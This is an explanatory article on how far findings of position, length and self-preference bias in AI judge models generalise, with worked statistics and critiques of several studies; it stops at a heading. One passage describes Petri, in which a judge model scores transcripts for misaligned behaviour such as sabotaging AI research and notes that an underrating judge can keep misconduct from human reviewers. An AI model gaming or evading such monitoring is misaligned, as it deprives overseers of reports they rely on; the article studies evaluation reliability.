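# How far findings of bias in AI judges hold across models, sessions and languages

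## What an AI judge is and what it means for a bias finding to generalise

An AI judge is a language model prompted to evaluate text, usually the answers of other language models. This is also called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. A simple program cannot mark answers to an open-ended request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", because there is no answer key. People can rate them, but a judge model is faster and cheaper, which is the main reason for using one. However, many studies report that judges' verdicts depend on things unrelated to the quality of the answers. Most of these studies test a limited set of judges on a few sets of questions, often only in English. Whether their results hold for another judge, on another day or in another language is a separate and harder question.

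### Two ways of judging

In pairwise judging, the judge sees one question and two answers and names the better answer or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) printed their prompt for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They told the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, write a short explanation, and then output A, B or C (for a tie). They also told it to ignore the answers' length and order and the assistants' names. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one by GPT-3.5 and one by a smaller open model, Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 chose the GPT-3.5 answer and called it more detailed. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers and asked again, GPT-4 chose the Vicuna answer and called that one more detailed.

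In pointwise scoring, the judge sees a single answer and gives it a grade, say from 1 to 10, or a yes/no verdict. For example, a judge might read a contract summary and the criterion "states the date on which the contract ends", then output "pass".

In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs per question and fifty make 1,225. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but it can miss small differences between two good answers. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute grades to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, which is a claim about how well results generalise across judges.

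Leaderboards use both formats. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company, which ranks AI models, grades AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work. Some judges compare two submissions on the quality of their analysis and presentation, and others check single submissions against pass/fail criteria. The company then turns the results into an Elo rating, a number borrowed from chess that summarises wins and losses. It uses a panel of three judges (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) for the pairwise comparisons to reduce bias towards any one model family. Only one of the three decides each comparison, so the panel reduces the effect of a judge's bias but does not remove it. The company uses a single judge, Gemini 4 Argon, for another of its benchmarks, on making videos from code.

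Developers also use judges to produce training data. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training better judges, lists "preference-based alignment" alongside evaluation as a standard use of judges. In this method, a model learns from pairs of answers in which one is labelled "better", and a judge can supply the label. If the judge is biased, the model trained on its labels would learn that bias.

In safety evaluations, the judge reads conversations. In a tool called Petri, for example, an "auditor" model puts the model under test through simulated scenarios, and a judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. The scores also determine which transcripts people read, because Petri, according to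 Anthropic, flags the most worrying ones for human review. If the judge underrates some kind of misconduct, people may never see it.

### The three biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Length bias is a tendency to favour longer (or shorter) answers more than their quality warrants. Self-preference is a tendency to favour the judge's own output over equally good output from another model.

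Zheng and colleagues drew attention to all three biases, which they called position bias, verbosity bias and self-enhancement bias. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges and found position bias in all of them and length bias to very different degrees. On self-preference, they wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether it exists. Later work often cites the paper for all three biases, so this inconclusive result deserves more attention than it gets.

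A bias in single verdicts does not necessarily distort the system ranking, which is the order of models that comes from adding up many verdicts. If every model's answers appear first half of the time, position bias helps and hurts each model about equally. Length bias does not cancel out in this way, because some models write longer answers than others. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy on questions with known correct answers. This supports using leaderboards for such questions, but it is weaker evidence for tasks like writing travel blogs, where there is no known correct answer to check against.

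### Consistency, agreement with people, and bias

Studies of AI judges address at least three different questions, and researchers have used the word "reliability" for more than one of them. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) complain in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that some papers use it to mean agreement with people, some use it to mean accuracy, and many don't define it.

Researchers measure a judge's repeat agreement, or test-retest reliability, by sending the same request again and counting how often the verdict stays the same. Measuring its agreement with people requires human labels for the same items. To test for systematic bias, researchers change something that ought not to matter, such as the order of the answers, and check whether the verdicts shift in one direction.

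A judge can repeat its own verdicts perfectly and still have a strong position bias and agree with people no more often than chance. Suppose a judge outputs "the first answer is better" whatever the prompt contains, and it is given 100 pairs, in 50 of which people prefer the first answer. It would agree with people in 50 cases. If it received the same 100 requests the next day, it would give the same 100 verdicts, so its repeat agreement would be perfect. If the answers in every pair were swapped, it would pick the other answer every time, which is the maximum possible position bias. A judge that tossed a coin would also agree with people about half the time, but it would have no position bias and would repeat only about half its verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) make the same point in *Reliability without Validity* about a judge that always favours position A, and they also found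 real judges with high repeat agreement and a strong position bias.

Even high agreement with people can be misleading. If the answer that people prefer comes first in 90 of the 100 pairs, the always-first judge agrees with people 90% of the time. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, a widely used test set for judges, puts the preferred answer first in every item, and they shuffled the positions before using it. Without the shuffle, the always-first judge would have had a perfect score.

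An AI judge can be consistent, agree well with people and still be biased. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) showed this with simulated data. Three simulated judge models graded 120 short requests by learners of English, five times under each of four wordings of the same instructions, and Kishore built a reward for length into their grades. Repeat agreement was .91 to .94. The averaged grades correlated at .88 with the average of three simulated human raters, and by the usual benchmarks the models agreed with the raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. None of these checks revealed the length bias. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between the models' grades and the human ones with the length of each text. The models gave an extra 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length (about ten words). Because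 the data are simulated, they don't show how common the problem is.

People have biases too. If human voters prefer long answers because they are long, a judge that reproduces their votes perfectly has the same bias, and comparing the judge with those votes will not reveal it.

### Cohen's kappa and its relatives

The always-first judge with its 90% agreement shows why a raw percentage is a poor measure. Two raters who ignore the items completely will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

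$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same label, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, explain kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

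Suppose a person and a judge each compare 100 pairs. The person picks the first answer 60 times and the judge picks it 70 times. They both pick the first answer on 55 pairs and the second on 25, so p_o is 0.80. The probability that both pick the first answer by chance is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, and the probability that both pick the second is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, so p_e is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. For the always-first judge, p_o and p_e are both 0.90, so kappa is zero.

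Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and concluded that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with human votes, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they take to be about one third because there are three labels (A, B and tie). But 85% observed agreement and 33% chance agreement give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, since their percentage leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. The older figures of Zheng and colleagues fit this reading. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes when they dropped ties and on 66% when they kept them. With chance agreement at one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49. The warning about "85% agreement" still holds, but a good part of the reason is that the percentage excludes ties, which are the hard cases.

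Cohen's kappa handles exactly two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles any fixed number. For each item it takes all possible pairs of raters and computes the share that agree, then averages over the items. For the chance part it pools the labels of all raters, where Cohen's version keeps each rater's habits separate. (Strictly speaking it extends a slightly different coefficient, Scott's pi, as Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, point out.)

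Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. *K-Alpha Calculator*, a paper on a tool for computing alpha, explains that the measure also accounts for how far apart two ratings are. On a ten-point scale, a 7 against an 8 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9. Alpha also handles missing ratings, which matters because AI judges sometimes produce no readable verdict. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half of the ratings in three simulated data sets, alpha stayed within 1% of the true value on average, while Fleiss' kappa, which has to discard every incomplete item, was off by more than 20% in all three.

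The values of all these coefficients depend on how common each label is, so Zapf and colleagues warn that comparing them across studies might not be possible. The coefficients also don't separate systematic bias from random error, so a low kappa could come from a noisy judge or a biased one. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists this drawback for both alpha and the kappas.

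### What a general claim asserts

The claim "AI judges favour longer answers" has no stated limits, so it covers every model that people use as a judge, every reasonable wording of the prompt, and any day, kind of task or language. A study observes only a few of each. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, but they used one pairwise prompt template and three English test sets over five weeks. Another half a million verdicts under the same conditions would make the figures for those conditions more precise, but would not show whether the findings hold in Swahili or with a differently worded prompt.

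The judges in a study are also a sample. Kishore distinguishes two claims that a researcher with three judge models can make. If the claim is only about those three, they are the whole population, and the finding doesn't need to generalise to other models. If they stand in for any capable model, their disagreements with one another count as error, and the claim becomes much less certain. How much less depends on the variance components, which are the shares of the variation that come from judges, prompts and runs. Researchers also choose well-known models rather than drawing judges at random, and Kishore warns that models with overlapping training data can share blind spots. Twenty-one judges may therefore provide much less evidence than twenty-one independent observations.

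A bias finding can fail to generalise in several ways, one of which is that the effect shrinks. To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues gave their judges pairs of very similar answers, both from GPT-3.5, so the judges had little besides position to decide on. They noted that the bias is less prominent in some other comparisons, and it may also be weaker in newer judges.

The bias may reverse when the prompt changes. Under the default prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of those pairs and the second in none. After the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, it favoured the second answer more often than the first. A study that used only one of these prompts would have reported a clear bias whose direction depended on the assistants' names.

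A bias may vary from judge to judge. If five judges favour long answers and five favour short ones just as strongly, the average bias is zero, which describes none of the ten. Most people who use a judge use only one or two, so an average over many judges is of limited help to them even when it is correct.

An apparent bias may also be a product of how it is measured. Long answers often contain more of what the question asked for, so even an unbiased judge's verdicts can correlate with length. In Kishore's simulated data, human scores also rose with length (a correlation of .38, against .56 for the models), and only the models' excess over the human correlation is bias. Self-preference is even harder to measure. A judge that ranks its own answers above where people put them may be favouring itself, or it may be favouring a style that several models share. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 and Claude-v1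 gave their own answers higher win rates than people did, but they also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, and Zheng and colleagues saw no easy way to do that.

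## Order effects tested on twenty-one judges

Position bias is the easiest of the three biases to test, because swapping the order of two answers does not change their quality. A fair judge should pick the same answer either way.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave three AI judges pairs of near-identical answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. All three tended to favour the first answer. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first on 30% of the pairs and whichever came second on 5%; the figures for GPT-3.5 were 50% and 1.2%. Adding three examples of good verdicts to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the researchers warned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

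Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that order could also decide a comparison between two different models. They had ChatGPT score answers by ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B to 80 questions. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, although the prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect the judgment. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won more often when its answer came first (51.3%) than when it came second (23.8%).

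The two studies found opposite biases in GPT-3.5. The ChatGPT that Wang and colleagues used was a version of GPT-3.5, and it strongly favoured the second answer, while the GPT-3.5 that Zheng and colleagues used favoured the first. One prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict, and the other asked for two scores and then an explanation. The answers being judged also differed, so it isn't clear what reversed the bias, but its direction evidently depended on more than the model.

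### Fifteen judges and three measures

A verdict can also change after a swap because the judge is erratic and would have changed it anyway. To separate the two causes, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, sent some requests three times without any change. They collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks, which they took from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a benchmark of software development. They computed three measures:

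- Repetition stability is the share of repeated verdicts that match the judge's most frequent verdict on the same request.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts. It runs from −1 (the judge always picks the first place) through 0 (no lean) to 1 (always the second).

The formula for preference fairness looks complicated, but it reduces to a subtraction. Let f be the number of pairs on which the judge picks the first place both times, and s the number on which it picks the second place both times. The researchers multiply each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs and take the difference:

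$$s\cdot\frac{s}{f+s} - f\cdot\frac{f}{f+s} = s - f$$

They then rescale the result to the range from −1 to 1.

Most judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, even at a temperature of 1, which lets a model's output vary. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the flips. Claude-3-Haiku had a stability of 0.90 on DevBench, but its position consistency was 0.23 and its preference fairness 0.75, so on about three quarters of the pairs it chose whichever answer came second. On MT-Bench its consistency was 0.57 and its fairness 0.18. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had almost no lean on MT-Bench (0.01) but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench (0.22). GPT-4 went from 0.02 on MT-Bench to −0.13 on DevBench, a lean towards the first answer. The benchmarks differ in both prompts and tasks, so either could be responsible for these changes.

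Shi and colleagues also report that judges are more consistent when one answer is much better than the other. This is very plausible, but their measure of the quality gap exaggerates the effect. They compute the gap from the judges' own verdicts and count each inconsistent pair as a tie, which pulls the win rate towards one half. With two answers, a gap of 0.4 therefore requires the judge to be consistent on at least 80% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence. They replaced ChatGPT's answers with those of a clearly weaker model, Alpaca-13B, and GPT-4's rate of conflicting verdicts fell from 46.3% to 5.0%. The rate for ChatGPT as a judge fell only from 82.5% to 52.5%.

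### The design of the 2026 study

Norman and colleagues published the largest test so far in June 2026. They tested 21 judges from nine providers (ten, counting the companies in the paper's list of models) on MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. All judges ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible.

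The study had three parts. The first compared verdicts with the human or correct labels on all three benchmarks. The second repeated the same requests three to five times and swapped the order of the answers, for 17 of the judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The third tested for position and length bias on MT-Bench. No judge showed more than a tiny length effect under the one prompt used.

On 14 April 2026, before running the ten newest models, the researchers wrote down seven hypotheses and kept them internally. They rightly don't claim that this amounts to preregistration, because one of the hypotheses described data they already had. It stated that at least one judge would combine repeat agreement above 0.95 with position bias above 0.10. The two judges that did, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were both in the batch the researchers had already tested.

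Another hypothesis was that three models built to reason before they answer would show little position bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.038), but GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) did not. However, the researchers had switched reasoning off or cut it to a minimum to keep the judges comparable, so the result provides very little evidence on whether reasoning reduces position bias.

There is some evidence from another study that reasoning reduces order effects. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, showed judges 500 pairs with the better answer first, then second, and measured what share of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the swap. The share was 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 9.1% for o4-mini and 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which they class as reasoning models, compared with 25.4% for Kimi-K2, 45.8% for Qwen3-8B and 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.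 The reasoning models are also stronger in general, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 0.083 may not apply to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on.

### Flip rate and net bias

The study defines position bias as |P(first wins) − 0.5|, where P(first wins) is the share of verdicts for the answer shown first when the judge sees every pair in both orders. This is a net figure, so a preference for the first position on some pairs can offset a preference for the second on others. The flip rate counts both, because it is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order.

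Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 200 verdicts with no ties. On 80 pairs it picks the same answer both times, so the answer shown first wins once and the answer shown second wins once. On 10 pairs it picks the answer shown first both times, and on the other 10 it picks the answer shown second both times. The answer shown first wins 80 + 20 = 100 of the 200 verdicts, so the net bias is zero, although the flip rate is 20%. If the judge had picked the answer shown first in all 20 flipped pairs, that position would have won 120 verdicts, and the net bias would have been 0.10 with the same flip rate.

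In general, with n pairs and no ties:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{f+s}{n}, \qquad \text{net bias} = \frac{|f-s|}{2n}$$

The flip rate matters to anyone relying on single verdicts, because the verdict on one pair in five depends on the order of the answers, whichever position the flips favor. The net bias matters more for a ranking in which one model's answers come first more often than another's.

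The published net bias ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, released less than a month after Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a net bias of 0.125, so a finding about "Gemini as a judge" would be of little use. Their test conditions differed slightly, since Pro had a small reasoning budget and Flash had none. The table gives figures for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Net bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeat agreement, MT-Bench |
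|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.988 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.188 | 0.916 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.932 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.164 | 0.935 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.977 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.121 | 0.917 |

Kimi K2.5 changes its verdict on almost one pair in ten when the order is reversed, but its net bias is close to zero because the changes in each direction nearly cancel out.

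Under the formulas above, net bias cannot exceed half the flip rate, but it does in five of the table's seven rows, all except those for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The likely reason is ties, which the published definition doesn't account for. If ties stay in the total, a judge with no position bias that calls 20% of its comparisons ties will pick the first answer in 40% of them, and the formula will still give a bias of 0.10. Some of the position bias the paper reports would then come only from judges calling ties.

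This affects the paper's best-known result, the two judges with high repeat agreement and "severe" position bias. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the net bias cannot exceed half the flip rate. It would then be at most 0.095 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.061 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both below the threshold of 0.10. The main point doesn't depend on the threshold. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs when the order was swapped but hardly ever when the same request was repeated, so its flips are a response to the order, and repeating the request would never have exposed them.

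Most judges flipped more often on harder items. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, with the largest increases for Llama 3.3 70B (7.7% to 25.3%) and GPT-4o-mini (12.7% to 38.0%). According to the paper's text, the rate rose at least 1.5-fold for seven of sixteen judges, but its full table shows such a rise for ten of seventeen. The rate fell for four judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 (3.8% to 2.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (3.5% to 2.0%). For these two, the JudgeBench rates amount to only seven or eight flips in 350 pairs, so the decreases could be chance, but the two clearly did not get worse. They also agree best with the correct answers on JudgeBench. Perhaps a pair is hard only for judges that can't find the error, and those judges have little besides the order to go on.

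### Why 85% agreement came out as a kappa of 0.48

After correcting only for chance, 85% agreement on MT-Bench would give a kappa of 0.78 with three equally common labels, or (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70 with two. Norman and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.48, and their tables suggest that ties explain most of the difference.

The notes to the paper's tables confirm that the agreement percentages leave out ties, but the kappas on MT-Bench almost certainly include them. On RewardBench, whose labels contain no ties, the two-label formula predicts the published kappa of all 21 judges to within 0.05. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.6% agreement should give a kappa of 0.91, and the paper reports 0.90. But on MT-Bench, where people did call ties, the same judge has 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, far below what the formula gives for either two or three labels.

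The paper calls the gap of 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench "universal". Chance explains the gap of about 10 points on RewardBench, but not the one on MT-Bench. Whether another study's 85% converts to 0.48 depends on how that study treated ties.

### Judges change places between benchmarks

Norman and colleagues also ranked the judges by kappa on each benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (14 according to the abstract). GPT-4o fell from 8th to 18th, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. The paper names Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the only judges in the top three on every benchmark, but Claude Opus 4.6 is 4th on RewardBench in the paper's table, by a margin of 0.001.

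On MT-Bench, the judges ranked 8th to 17th all have kappas between 0.430 and 0.451. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but each kappa would have a standard error of about 0.014 if all 2,391 items were independent. The items come from only 80 questions, so they aren't independent, and the true standard error is probably larger. The order of these ten judges is therefore mostly noise, and so is part of any shift in rank that starts from those places.

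Llama 3.3 70B falls far behind Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.28 against 0.88. On MT-Bench the two are only 0.02 apart, so a team that had validated Llama on MT-Bench alone would have had no warning of the gap. Ties may contribute to this difference. When kappa includes ties, a judge scores higher by calling them where people do, but that skill is useless on a benchmark where one answer is always correct.

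### The same judges on other material

These figures all come from tests that used one prompt template and English text over five weeks in March and April 2026, and the net bias comes from MT-Bench alone. Several later studies tested some of the same models on other material and got very different results.

GPT-oss 120B changed its verdict on 5.2% of the MT-Bench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), it did so on 24% of 1,200 pairs of summaries, the lowest rate of four judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, 53%. The four judges weren't allowed to declare a tie. A judge that sees no difference between two summaries must still pick one, and its choice can depend on their order in the prompt.

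Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest net bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that it strongly favoured the second-placed answer on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. Among the 908 pairs where position affected its verdicts, it chose the second-placed answer in both orders on 794 and the first-placed answer in both orders on one.

At the other extreme, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, found errors after a swap in all eight of its judges, with an average error rate of 31.4% and a lowest rate of 24.4%. Its definition of an error is strict and includes a change from a tie to a preference.

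These results don't necessarily contradict one another, because the studies differ in how similar the answers are, whether the judge may declare a tie, and what counts as a flip. But no single number for Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias could describe them all. The most repeatable finding concerns a weak judge, Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest net bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench and the second-highest sensitivity to position of the 11 judges that Zhou and colleagues tested on different data.

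### Swapping the order as a remedy

The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the answers exchanged. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders and called everything else a tie. Shi and colleagues object that this does not mitigate the bias. The judge does remain as sensitive to order as before, but the order can no longer determine which answer wins. The method loses information, however. Claude-v1 was consistent on 23.8% of the near-identical pairs, so nearly all the rest would have counted as ties.

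If the judge gives graded verdicts, averaging keeps more of the information. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. A verdict runs from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). It is the sum of a preference q for one of the answers, which changes sign when that answer moves to second place, and a preference b for the first place, which does not:

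$$v_1 = q + b, \qquad v_2 = -q + b$$

The judge's preference for an answer, q, is half the difference between the two verdicts, and its preference for the first position, b, is half their sum. If a judge calls the first answer much better (+2) and then declares a tie (0) after the swap, q and b are both 1, so the judge slightly prefers both that answer and the first position. The rule that turns inconsistent pairs into ties would have discarded the preference for the answer. The model is only approximate, since a judge already at +2 can't go higher. Swapping also doesn't remove biases that move with the answer, such as a bonus for length or for the judge's own style, because q includes them.

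Balancing the order can improve accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues compared verdicts with their own majority labels on the 80 questions. GPT-4 matched 52.7% of the labels at first and 62.5% after they asked for the explanation before the scores and averaged six answers, three in each order. Six answers in a single order gave 60.9%, so balancing the order added 1.6 percentage points, or about one question. It added 3.1 points for ChatGPT, the more biased judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) likewise reports that, for judges that pick a score from a list, balancing the order does not necessarily bring the scores closer to human ratings.

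Swapping every pair also doubles the number of judgments. Assigning the order at random requires no extra judgments and is enough for a ranking built from many comparisons, although single verdicts stay unreliable. Another option is to swap a few pairs, estimate each judge's position effect and correct for it. *DIAL* (2026) takes this approach. Its results stayed stable when only 5% of the pairs had a swapped copy, while the results of methods that ignore the order got worse. The estimated effects differed between judges in size and sign, so a correction worked out for one judge can't simply be applied to another.

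## Length bias: two studies of 2026 that disagree

Length bias is harder to measure than position bias because researchers can't lengthen an answer without changing what it says. This helps explain why two 2026 studies got such different results for the same judges.

The belief that judges prefer long answers goes back to 2023. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original list. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). So even in 2023, the preference was strong in only two of the three judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* summarises other early work, which found that judges favour longer answers more than people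 do.

### Opposite results for the same five judges

Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. They concluded that people who validate judges no longer need to make length bias a main concern under standard pairwise prompts, but cautioned that they had tested only one prompt.

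Soumik (2026) tested five of the same models in a paper on ways to reduce judge bias. (The paper by Shi and colleagues has the same main title, *Judging the Judges*.) Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions and then expanded them from an average of 64 words to 178. Soumik scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models preferred the longer answers (+0.24 to +0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o had almost no preference (−0.04).

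| Judge | Correlation, Norman and colleagues | Soumik, revised score | Soumik, first version | Estimate for the 34 true expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | −0.20 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | −0.24 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | −0.36 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | −0.24 | unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | −0.76 | −0.65 |

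The two numbers measure different things. The correlation is based on answers that models wrote normally. If the longer answers are often more complete, even an unbiased judge would tend to favour them, producing a positive correlation, and a correlation of zero could mean that the judge is biased towards short answers. Interpreting the correlation requires the same figure for human votes, which the paper doesn't give.

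Constructed pairs keep the question and most of the content fixed, so they come closer to isolating length. But they test only one kind of lengthening, done by one model, and the longer answer may contain useful explanation as well as filler. Soumik treats "tie" as the right verdict, which is debatable when one answer is nearly three times as long as the other. The 2023 repeated-list test was cleaner in this respect because the repetition added no new information.

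### Is a correlation near zero plausible?

A correlation near zero between length and the judges' verdicts would be surprising. The 21 judges agree with people on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench pairs that people didn't call a tie, so if people's votes correlated clearly with length, the judges' verdicts should too. For the correlation to be near zero, either longer answers on MT-Bench must hardly ever be better, or every judge must penalise length by just enough to cancel their advantage.

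In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges compared news summaries of uncontrolled length. The correlation between length difference and verdict was about 0.25, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. Two of the four judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B, are also among the 21 judges in the other study, where their correlations are only 0.010 and 0.002. That study used chat answers rather than summaries, but the gap is very large for a change of task to explain.

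Norman and colleagues contrast their result with studies from 2023 in which style and length explained 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.01 explains 0.01% of the variance. Taken literally, the comparison would mean that the effect had shrunk by a factor of 2,000 to 4,000.

The figures are also suspiciously close together. If the researchers used all 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move each correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, yet all 21 lie within about half that distance of zero. (The judges read the same pairs, so their chance errors are partly shared and the coincidence is less remarkable than it looks.)

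A mistake in how the verdicts were coded could produce this pattern. Suppose answer X has 300 words, answer Y has 100, and a judge prefers X in both orders. The length difference, first answer minus second, is +200 when X comes first and −200 when Y does. If the verdict is recorded by position, "first wins" goes with +200 and "second wins" with −200, which gives a positive correlation. If it is recorded by answer, "X wins" goes with both differences, so any mostly consistent judge would get a correlation near zero, however strong its length bias. This is only a guess, but the researchers plan to release the individual verdicts, which would show whether it is right. Until then, the result is weak evidence that length bias has disappeared.

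### Sixteen expansions that came out shorter

The first version of Soumik's paper reported that all five judges preferred the shorter answer, with scores from −0.20 to −0.76. The answer meant to be an expansion always came first, and Soumik counted every vote for it as a vote for the longer answer. But in 16 of the 50 pairs, it was shorter than the original. The revised version scores each pair by the answers' actual lengths, and under that scoring three of the five judges prefer the longer answer.

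The new scoring reverses the sign of only those 16 pairs, so it can raise a judge's score by at most 2 × 16/50, or 0.64. The scores of Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rose by exactly 0.64, which suggests that these judges chose the longer answer in all 16 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 0.60. The last column of the table gives an estimate of each judge's score on the other 34 pairs, where the expansion really was longer, assuming that the verdicts stayed the same between the two versions. Soumik probably ran GPT-4o again, since its number of ties on MT-Bench fell from 34 to 14, so it has no estimate. Under two other prompts, some scores rose by slightly more than 0.64, so a few other verdicts must have changed too, and the estimates are approximate.

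On these 34 pairs, the scores of Llama and the two Gemini models are within about one standard error (0.17) of zero. Most of their "preference for longer answers" comes from the pairs in which the expansion failed. The paper doesn't explain why those expansions came out short. If some of them broke off early or left things out, the judges were right to reject them.

Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, clearly preferred the unexpanded answers, and the revised score of −0.12 greatly understates this preference. The longer answer always came first in these pairs, so a preference for whichever answer came second could produce the same result. This explanation seems unlikely, since on MT-Bench Claude chose the first answer slightly more often than the second (161 times to 141).

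Soumik also included a control of 25 further pairs, each consisting of a good answer of about 485 words and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. This shows that Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't simply pick the shorter text. The control can't show whether a judge favours length, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100%.

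The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. With only 50 pairs, Claude's change could be noise, though GPT-4o's larger change is less likely to be.

### Formatting and position

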